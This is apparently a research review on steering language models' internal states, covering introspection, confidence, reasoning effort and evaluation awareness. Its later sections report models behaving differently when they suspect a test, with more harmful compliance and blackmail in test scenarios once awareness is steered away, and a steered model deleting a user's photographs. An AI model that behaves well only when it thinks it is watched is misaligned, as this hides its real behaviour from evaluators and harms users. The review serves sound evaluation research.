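Models do sometimes identify the injected concept, and Lindsey's 20% consists entirely of such cases. Guessing can't easily explain them, since there are hundreds of possible concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that steering makes a model talk about a concept whether or not the model has recognised it. They give the same answer to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a model's stored activations still distinguish the injected concept after steering has stopped. That information may persist without the model using it to report on itself. However, switching off the steering made no significant difference to mentions of the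 concept at layers 20 to 40, so naming the concept at those layers doesn't seem to depend on steering the reply.

### A tendency to say yes

Steering might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias toward "yes", though in 22.7% of steered trials Qwen answered that it had a special interest in fruits.

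The researchers found more bias when the false claim resembled the original experiment. They told Qwen they could give it the feeling of having hands, and would do so on half the trials. With strong steering at layer 30, Qwen reported feeling hands 29% of the time. It agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16.3% of trials. Both rates were lower than the rate at which Qwen reported thoughts injected into its own mind at the same layer, so the researchers still see evidence of introspection there.

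At many other layers, the steered model was about as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence, as into itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the layers where these rates differed as evidence that a model has direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this when they asked about the model itself in a prompt as long as the one about the other model and found similarly low rates, which suggests that prompt length had produced much of the difference.

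Counting "yes" answers can also hide a bias toward "yes" when that answer starts out very unlikely, as the forum post *Introspection or entropy?* points out. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the log-odds start at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" stays below 0.1%. If they start at −2 for the detection question, the probability rises from 12% to 73%.

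In the post's experiments on 14 open models, injection shifted answers to the detection question and the factual questions by about the same amount on average, though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the correct answer was "yes", injection often pushed the model towards "no", so the post proposes that steering mostly weakens strong preferences. This may not be true of larger models. In the two that Lederman and Mahowald tested, injection raised the odds of "yes" to the detection question in the middle layers, even on trials where the model finally answered "no", but tended to lower them on unrelated questions.

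The post's most useful test for cross-steering is a mismatch test. The researcher asked each model whether it detected a thought about oceans, and injected either "oceans" or a very different concept such as "masquerades". A model that can identify its state should be more likely to say "yes" when the concepts match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. The injections covered seven depths and five strengths, so an average over all of them could miss an ability confined to one layer.

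### Injected pain

A model might report emotions better than arbitrary words, since an emotion can affect everything it writes. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, using a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found for pain. He steered Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 32B) along it while they did neutral tasks. He also tested the Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of added weights that reduces their trained denial of feelings.

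In a new turn, Ferrara asked each model whether its state had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. He compared the answer with one from a text-only control, in which the model read the same conversation with no vector. The 7B and 8B models never reported pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the other combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 without it, and it sometimes reported a change without identifying it as pain.

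A probe at the point where the report began distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, so the information needed to tell them apart was available to the models. The choice of vector also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain vector and 29% under the sadness vector.

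The models gave these reports after the steering had stopped, so Ferrara also kept the vector on while they answered. With the vector at 0.6 times the usual activation length, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At 1.5 times, Llama named it in 37.8%, which looks like a successful self-report.

To check this, Ferrara asked the same steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Llama named pain in 38.3% of those judgements. The vector seems to have affected whatever Llama wrote, including its "report" on itself. At this strength, most responses did not properly answer the question, and a second model had to classify them. The 95% interval for the difference between the two tasks runs from −10.8 to 9.7 points, so some of the responses could still be real self-reports. The weaker steering is more informative, because the models could still answer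 the question and almost never named pain.

Pain exceeded the neutral-passage control in only one of the five configurations, the 7B Qwen model with the adapter, and by 2.2 points. Fear and sadness had clearer effects. In six of 20 cases, shown in the table, the model named the injected emotion significantly more often in itself than in the passage.

| Model | Emotion | Relative strength | In itself | In the passage |
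|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fear | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | Fear | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fear | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fear | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sadness | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sadness | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

In two other cases, the model named sadness less often in itself than in the passage. Ferrara also looked at the probabilities of the answer options in the 7B and 8B models. In Qwen, joy, calm, anger, the ocean and music sometimes raised the probability of their own label more than those of the other labels, as did fear with the adapter. Pain and sadness never did, and no state did in Llama. These shifts rarely changed the model's answer. Whether a self-report works as a readout may therefore depend on both the state and the model.

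### Separate parts for "whether" and "where"

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce such reports. They showed a model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers scored only its first output token, so it couldn't draw on text it had already written.

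Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B identified the right token in 54% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. Choosing at random among the ten would score 10%. The researchers had kept the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so other concepts would probably score lower. The false alarm rate depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a token in 87% of runs without an injection.

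Two groups of attention heads affected the answer in different ways. The first group, which the researchers call gate heads, is a set of 32 heads they selected from the middle layers of each model. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with what they would have been without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The second group is one or two router heads in a later layer. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different token, the model's answer tended to change to match that token.

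Another experiment combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model's answer usually matched the router heads' token. But restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the model report any position less often, even though the router heads still carried the location.

This supports the idea that detecting a change is separate from describing it, but the description here is only a position, so a model could score perfectly without distinguishing "bread" from "oceans". Detection depends on the vector to some extent, since accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same length. Testing whether a model can identify the changed state would require labels for the states themselves, such as "confidence" and "effort".

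### Controls for a report-based readout

If a researcher in a cross-steering study asks a model which of two states has changed, a default answer like "apple" could easily mislead them.

| Vector added | "Confidence" | "Effort" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Confidence | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Effort | 45% | 5% | 50% |

When a model is steered with the confidence vector, nine out of ten of the changes it reports correctly name confidence. But it gives the same answers when steered with the effort vector, so its answers don't show which state the researcher changed. This is only visible when comparing how often the model names each state under different vectors. The test also needs enough unsteered runs to rule out a substantial rate of false alarms.

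To check for yes-bias, the researcher should ask about impossible changes in prompts of the same length and format, and compare shifts in log-odds as well as the number of "yes" answers. In half the questions, "yes" should mean that nothing was changed. The random-direction control should use vectors that disrupt the output as much as the state vectors do.

Having the model reread the same conversation without the vector shows how much it could have inferred from its own text. This matters a great deal for an effort vector, because the length of the answer may reveal the change. As a direct equivalent of the neutral-passage control, the researcher can add a confidence vector and ask the model how confident another writer sounds. If that rating rises as much as the model's rating of itself, the self-report is no evidence that the model has read its own state. The researcher should collect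 both ratings with and without the vector active during the reply, using steering weak enough for the model to answer normally.

Training a model to report its states can show that the information is available, but the trained reports need the same tests. Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B to name pain and five other injected states, and the model named all six correctly on new tasks. When he injected sadness, which was not one of the six, the model reported pain every time.

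## Can confidence be changed without changing accuracy or effort?

Researchers have raised and lowered a model's stated confidence while its answer stayed the same, and they have used steering to lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning. But none of the studies discussed here steers both confidence and effort and measures both each time, so we don't know whether changing one also changes the other. There is more evidence about accuracy, and it suggests that confidence and accuracy are at least partly separable, although accuracy had little or no chance to change in several of the experiments.

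### Three measures of confidence

Researchers use a model's stated confidence and its output confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer while generating it. Some also train a probe to predict, before the model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem. They treat the probe's score as the model's belief that the problem is solvable.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and output confidence in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but each measure independently helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

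In Gemma, a probe of the activation just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in output confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The researchers conclude that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal state. A vector that raises one might therefore leave the other unchanged.

### Why accuracy must be measured too

Suppose steering raises a model's average stated confidence from 60% to 80%. If its accuracy also rises from 60% to 80%, the model has become better at the task and its confidence reflects that. If accuracy stays at 60%, steering has made the model overconfident. A researcher who records only confidence can't tell these cases apart.

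Researchers usually build a confidence vector by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on high- and low-confidence questions. The high-confidence questions tend to be easier, so the vector may partly encode how easy a question is. One precaution is to use only questions that the model answered correctly.

The researcher should also count how many answers changed, since gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out.

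Output confidence can, in principle, change without affecting any answer. A model gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If four options have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 61% at a temperature of $\tau = 1$ and 85% at $\tau = 0.5$. The options stay in the same order, so a model that always picks the most probable one gives the same answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's overconfidence this way, applying $\tau = 4.1$ after the model had finished computing. Steering inside the model may change the answer, because later layers may reorder the options.

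### Changing the rating of a fixed answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered stated confidence most directly. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They built the steering vectors from 50 correct answers, 25 with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest. The vectors were 6% or 15% as long as a typical activation.

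Adding the vector at the line break just after the answer raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. This worked best at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The researchers infer that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has processed it, before it reaches the request for a rating, and retrieves the result later.

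In a second experiment, the researchers used no steering vector and instead replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. When a high-confidence question received an activation from a low-confidence one, the confidence rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused much smaller changes. The researchers had matched the questions and answers for length, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

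These experiments show that an internal signal affects the rating when the question and answer stay the same. They don't test whether steering also changes accuracy or reasoning length, because the answer was already in the prompt and the researchers told the model to give only a rating.

The stated rating also seems to depend on more than the probabilities that produced the answer. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in ratings, and the activation at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer did not change the rating. The model would normally select the first word of its answer at that token, so the result is consistent with separate processes for answering and rating. A stronger test would be to steer the model while it writes its own answer and check whether the answer changes while the rating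 stays the same.

### Steering the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues let Gemma either answer a four-option question or choose a fifth option to abstain. They steered the model on 500 questions with vectors up to 6% of the typical activation length. The first and last columns below come from their results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
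|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. If the questions Gemma answered under low-confidence steering had the same results under high-confidence steering, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. These were presumably harder, so average accuracy would fall even if Gemma's ability had not changed. The vector may therefore have changed only Gemma's willingness to answer, but it could also have changed which of the four options Gemma preferred. Removing the fifth option and steering Gemma on all 500 questions would test this.

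The vector also may not represent confidence. The researchers built it by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which it had little preference between the two. A general reluctance to abstain would also separate these groups.

The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in output confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained only when abstaining, the fifth option, was the most probable. A shift in probability away from abstaining is therefore nearly the same thing as a fall in abstention.

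*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions that track uncertainty in the model's output probabilities on factual questions. These directions also carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to decisions about whether to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, so they can influence delegation but are not the only thing that does. As with abstention, a change in which questions the model delegates can change its accuracy on the ones it keeps, even if its ability stays the same.

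*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* comes closer to showing that confidence can be changed without changing accuracy. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with its uncertainty when it answered the same question directly. In another, it chose whether to answer or delegate. Training on the second task improved performance on the first, even though the training labels recorded only whether to answer or delegate. When the researchers then intervened on the relevant directions, the model's confidence reports changed while its answer accuracy stayed largely the same.

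That is the most direct evidence here that stated confidence can change without accuracy, because the researchers measured the two together. Some individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving overall accuracy the same. The tasks also use direct answers, so they offer little information about effort.

### Does believing a problem is solvable help to solve it?

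In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model "believe" it can solve a problem improves its results. They trained probes on 423 maths problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had not, matched for topic and length. The probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would succeed with 74% accuracy. They then added this probe's direction to the model's activations at that token while the model worked on problems it was likely to fail.

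| Problems | Probe score without and with steering | Accuracy without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04, 0.97 | 8.4%, 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11, 0.95 | 12.6%, 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08, 0.96 | 10.9%, 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15, 0.94 | 13.1%, 13.1% |

The researchers conclude that the model's belief does not influence its problem solving. The jump in the probe score weakly supports this conclusion, because they steered with the probe's own weights, which raises the score by construction. They would need another measure, such as stated confidence or willingness to attempt the problem, to show that the belief had changed.

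Raising confidence would also be unlikely to help a model solve problems it lacks the skill for. Lowering confidence on problems the model can solve is a better test, because accuracy has room to fall. Sanyal and colleagues report that accuracy did not change in that test either, but the test used the same kind of direction, so it has the same weakness.

They explain the null result by geometry. For each set of activations, they computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions account for most of the variation:

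$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The ratio was 34 to 44 for activations recorded before the model answered and 16 to 18 for those recorded during its reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a small push in the larger space can't change what happens in the smaller one. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine whether one stage controls the next, because a single direction in the first stage could still control the second.

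There is also evidence that accuracy can fall while confidence stays high. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models that differ in size, numerical precision, memory and amount of reasoning. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. In some narrow ranges, models lost much of their ability but remained highly confident. Partial or outdated memory caused more overconfidence than complete ignorance.

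Together with the Llama-3.1-8B result, this resembles a double dissociation, since one intervention changes confidence with little effect on accuracy, and others reduce accuracy with little effect on confidence. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and interventions all differ. A proper comparison would apply both kinds of intervention to the same model and questions.

### Steering the length of reasoning

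Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so effort can vary much more than in multiple-choice tasks. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied five such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. From the activation just before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted how many tokens the reasoning would take. Across a range of models, predicted and actual lengths correlated at over 0.8.

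The researchers then built a steering vector from maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average at each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. The researchers averaged them to get the steering vector.

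Subtracting this vector made the reasoning shorter and generally lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Adding it made the reasoning longer. At moderate strengths, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain on any single benchmark was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so this means fewer than two more problems solved per attempt. Stronger steering brought no further gains and sometimes reduced accuracy.

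The effect of reduced effort on accuracy depended on the task. Sheng and colleagues substantially cut the number of reasoning tokens on the easiest maths problems and on a general knowledge benchmark without reducing accuracy. Effort can therefore be changed separately from accuracy when the model is reasoning more than it needs to. On harder problems, steering is more likely to remove reasoning that the model needs.

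Steering changed the length of the reasoning partly by changing how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends it. Adding the vector made the marker less likely, and subtracting the vector made it more likely. This effect was much larger than the effect on randomly chosen tokens. A vector that only delayed the end of the reasoning could change effort without changing confidence.

But the vector came from a contrast between hard and easy problems, so it may also raise the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty. If so, adding it should lower stated confidence as well as lengthen the reasoning. The main results cover length and accuracy but not confidence, so they don't show whether the vector represents effort or perceived difficulty.

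The experiment also weakens the geometric explanation of the null result on solvability. Like the solvability vector, this vector came from activations recorded before the model started to reason, but steering with it changed the model's later reasoning.

### Confidence and effort in ordinary use

If low confidence normally made a model work harder, we might expect it to reason longer on problems where it is unsure. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine models in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. Each model rated its chance of success from 0 to 1 before solving a problem and rated its answer afterwards. Higher ratings were associated with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason more or less when they were confident than when they were uncertain.

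The researchers then controlled effort externally by training a small classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings for 100 problems and using it to decide when the model should try again. Accuracy on 1,859 other questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making the model continue its reasoning with cues such as "Wait" raised accuracy to only 51.5%. The ratings therefore contained information about where more work would help, which the model was not fully using.

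Confidence ratings often differed little between repeated attempts at the same problem and did not reliably identify the best attempt. Stated confidence may therefore reflect the problem's difficulty more than a particular answer's quality. This would be consistent with a single variable, perceived difficulty, affecting both confidence and effort.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate their effort, ability and confidence, among other things, after each of 38 kinds of task. Effort here means the model's own rating of how hard it worked, not the length of its reasoning. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, predicted failure better than confidence, by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average. Part of this advantage may come from choosing the best of several ratings for each model. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability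 and confidence were more useful for recalling facts.

The effort rating also improved predictions that already used confidence. This could mean that models represent the two separately, or that both are noisy ratings of the same variable. If each rating equals that variable plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/2$, so the second rating helps even though it measures nothing new. The researchers also found that ratings of effort, ability and understanding tended to group together, separately from emotional ratings such as pleasantness.

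### Why a missing correlation is weak evidence

Confidence could still affect effort despite the finding of Cao and colleagues. Suppose a hard problem adds four reasoning steps because there is more to work out, but also lowers the model's confidence by 10 points, which makes it give up four steps sooner. These effects cancel out, so the model writes the same number of steps for hard and easy problems, and confidence appears unrelated to effort. But raising confidence by 10 points on the same problem would make the model write four more steps.

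The opposite mistake is also possible. If difficulty lowers confidence and separately lengthens the reasoning, confidence and reasoning length will be correlated even though neither affects the other. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would reduce both mistakes, but this requires a good measure of difficulty for each model.

Confidence could affect effort within each model even if the pattern is inconsistent across models. For example, one model might reason longer when it is confident and another when it is unsure, so the average effect over the two would be close to zero.

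Steering avoids some of these problems because the researcher changes confidence while keeping the question fixed. But the steering vector must change little besides confidence, and the vectors used in the studies above have not been fully shown to do this.

### The experiment that is still needed

The missing experiment would add a confidence vector and a length vector to the same reasoning model, separately and together, and measure stated confidence, output confidence, accuracy, changed answers and reasoning length each time. The six-state study steered self-assessed capability and effort, but reported only the score for the steered state. The table shows what four simple hypotheses predict if one vector raises confidence and the other lengthens reasoning.

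| Hypothesis | Effect of the confidence vector on length | Effect of the length vector on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate states | None | None |
| Both depend on perceived difficulty | Shorter | Lower |
| Low confidence causes more effort | Shorter | None |
| More reasoning builds confidence | None | Higher |

The last hypothesis has some support. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that information about the eventual confidence rating increased during the reasoning and peaked at its last token. A longer chain of reasoning might therefore change the rating by giving the model more to evaluate.

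A change in confidence under the length vector could arise in two ways. The vector might act on the rating directly, or the model might rate its answer differently because it has written more. The fixed-answer design can separate them. The researcher would first generate reasoning with the length vector, then remove the vector and ask for a rating. Any change from the unsteered rating would have to come from the text. The researcher would then take reasoning from an unsteered run and add the length vector only while the model rates the answer. Any change would then be a direct effect on confidence, since the reasoning, the answer and its accuracy would be unchanged.

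## Can evaluation awareness be changed without changing other things?

Steering can change how often a model remarks that it may be in a test, but researchers have not shown that steering leaves everything else unchanged. Steering against evaluation awareness often makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. This may show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what testers want to know, or it may be a side effect of the steering vector. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because "evaluation awareness" covers several measures that don't change together.

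### One variable or several?

Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's scores hardly correlated with the models' remarks about being tested, yet steering along the probe's direction increased those remarks. They also computed mutual information, which can detect a relation of any shape and is zero when two measures are unrelated. It stayed below 0.04 nats and within about 0.006 nats of the value for random directions. The probe's best rank correlation was lower than that of random directions in four of the six models, but higher in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

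A weak correlation and a clear steering effect are compatible. Almost all the answers got a grade of 0, which limits how large the correlation could be. If a share $p$ of answers gets a higher grade, and we treat those grades as equal, a perfect probe would reach a rank correlation of only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the published shares.

| Model | Answers graded above 0 | Highest possible correlation |
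|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Heidari and colleagues argue that a probe that captured the signal behind the remarks would give a clearly nonzero correlation despite the zeros. Such a correlation is nearly impossible for Nemotron3-49B. The results for Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-32B are better evidence of a weak relation, because a correlation of about 0.4 was possible for those models and the probe did no better than chance.

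The prompts also varied too little, since all 1,000 were tests from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Suppose a model remarks on a test only when its internal signal exceeds 10, and the signal is about 1 in ordinary chats and 4 to 6 on MASK prompts. A probe could then separate tests from chats perfectly and still not predict any remarks, while a push of 8 would produce remarks on every MASK prompt. The pushes in this study were large, reaching 80% of the typical activation length in Qwen3-8B, where the average grade rose by about 1.5 points.

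Steering in the other direction, towards real use, did not consistently lower the grades, but they had little room to fall because the unsteered averages were between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers compared their probe with random directions on accuracy and correlation, but they report no such comparison for steering.

The measured amount of stated awareness also depends on the grader's instructions. Heidari and colleagues regraded the same answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with looser instructions. In the Olmo models that had been trained further, 57% to 67% of answers scored above zero, compared with 3% to 6% under the strict instructions. The researchers read 80 answers that had scored 0 under the strict instructions and at least 75 under the looser ones. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most contained reasoning about a role or an instruction, so the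 strict grades seem more accurate.

Training can also change the measures separately. Olmo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could repeat their tests at each stage. The stages are, in order, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and training for reasoning.

| Stage | Olmo3-7B answers graded above 0 | Olmo3-32B answers graded above 0 |
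|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

A probe could already separate tests from chats in the base models, and it became more accurate after fine-tuning on example answers. The probe's direction also changed at that point, with a cosine to the base model's direction of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The directions at the three later stages were almost identical to one another (cosine of at least 0.998), but the 32B model's remarks nearly doubled between the first and last of those stages.

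The effect of steering followed yet another pattern. According to the paper's abstract, it grew at every stage, which fits the 7B model. But in the 32B model, according to the researchers' description of their plots, the effect was largest in the base model, was smaller after the next two stages, and partly recovered after training for reasoning.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also divides evaluation awareness into parts. Heidari and colleagues summarise these as an internal signal, the model's behavioural ability to detect a test, and how easily an intervention can change that ability. The behavioural detector mostly tracked benchmark format. A steering vector may change the internal signal without changing what the model says about tests, or the reverse, so a cross-steering matrix needs a separate column for each.

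### Steering reasoning models towards and away from tests

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe on passages in which three 32-billion-parameter models reasoned about whether the user was testing them. They then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the direction it found. A grader checked the models' reasoning for remarks about being tested, and also for signs that the model took the scenario to be unreal ("scenario recognition"). A separate set contained 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript, in which one version named a real institution and the other an obviously made-up one.

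| Model and steering | Remarks on being tested | Scenario recognition | Harmful tasks done, real name | Harmful tasks done, made-up name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, less aware | 0.8% | 7.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| QwQ, unsteered | 17.7% | 32.0% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| QwQ, more aware | 57.9% | 71.2% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, less aware | 6.2% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3, unsteered | 22.9% | 31.0% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
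| Qwen3, more aware | 44.7% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen, less aware | 0.9% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Distill-Qwen, unsteered | 11.7% | 21.5% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Distill-Qwen, more aware | 27.9% | 55.4% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

Scenario recognition moved with test awareness in every model. In Distill-Qwen, steering towards test awareness raised scenario recognition by 34 points and test awareness, the intended target, by only 16. But this study could not have separated the two well. The probe's negative examples contained neither kind of remark, so the probe could succeed by detecting either one. The grader's instructions also defined scenario recognition mainly as questioning whether the user's intent was to test, which overlaps with the definition of test awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem call the concepts entangled and note that both often appear in a single sentence.

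Reducing QwQ's evaluation awareness made it carry out fewer harmful tasks, while the same kind of edit roughly doubled the number that Qwen3 carried out. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 had been holding back because it suspected a test. That would be a real effect of evaluation awareness, but steering Qwen3 towards awareness also slightly increased the number of harmful tasks. The coefficients went up to 0.35 for suppressing awareness but only 0.07 for raising it, so the stronger effect of suppression may partly reflect a stronger edit.

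If the edit made a model treat every task as real, the gap in compliance between tasks with made-up names and tasks with real ones should shrink. In Qwen3, it grew from 17 points to 26. In QwQ, it shrank from 34 to 24, but the model still did nearly twice as many tasks with made-up names as with real ones. The edits seem to have changed the models' overall compliance more than their response to signs of a test. Some gap could remain even if the edit worked as intended, though, because a model might reasonably rate forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist as less harmful, whether or not it treats the task as a test.

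The main experiments include no random edits of the same size and no test of general ability, so we can't tell how much of the change in compliance depends on this particular direction. When the researchers asked for harmful text instead of a tool call, the grader's compliance labels did not change significantly, but the researchers doubted the grader could recognise partial refusals.

### Evidence from system cards

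Developers have applied similar methods to their own models and published the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing Anthropic tests had dropped to 0%, and subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector raised it to roughly 8%. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers used sparse autoencoder features as well as vectors from contrasting sentences, some of which described a scenario as fiction or as real. Such a vector may change whether a model treats events as fictional, including when people ask for fiction in ordinary use.

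The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes the rise in certain kinds of bad behaviour as modest. A passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, apparently from the same card, reports that one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had substantially smaller effects, which suggests that the effect was specific to that vector. The passage also reports that the unsteered model very often recognised a blackmail scenario as a test without mentioning it, according to a tool that describes a model's activations in words.

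*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that steering the model against awareness of tests and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator. The steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that the effect of steering on deception and on omitting important information was slightly larger than in earlier models, but still modest.

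The pattern in Mythos Preview has at least two explanations. The model may have been refusing harmful requests partly because it suspected a test, and may have had no tendency to deceive that this suspicion was masking. Or the vectors may have directly weakened its tendency to refuse, which would increase cooperation with misuse and leave deception mostly unchanged. The notes also describe a plot of six steering conditions in which more evaluation awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. If losing awareness were the main cause of the misbehaviour, we would expect the opposite. But the notes may not describe the plot correctly, and six conditions with different vectors are too few to establish a trend.

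### A vector about bookshelves

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a large open model, in a test where the model can blackmail someone. Their results cast doubt on what counts as a neutral control. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary written with AI, that the researchers also steered with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences. The sentences in one pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf.

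The shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it often said that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone. The team monitored maths and tool-use scores to check that steering had not badly damaged the model, so such damage is unlikely to explain the result.

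Random vectors may be too weak a control, since they can have little effect unless they are very long, as in Lindsey's tests. A vector built from real sentences, even irrelevant ones, probably lies along directions that the model uses, so it is a fairer comparison for a vector built the same way. The random controls used for Opus 4.6 therefore can't rule out an effect like the one in GLM-5.

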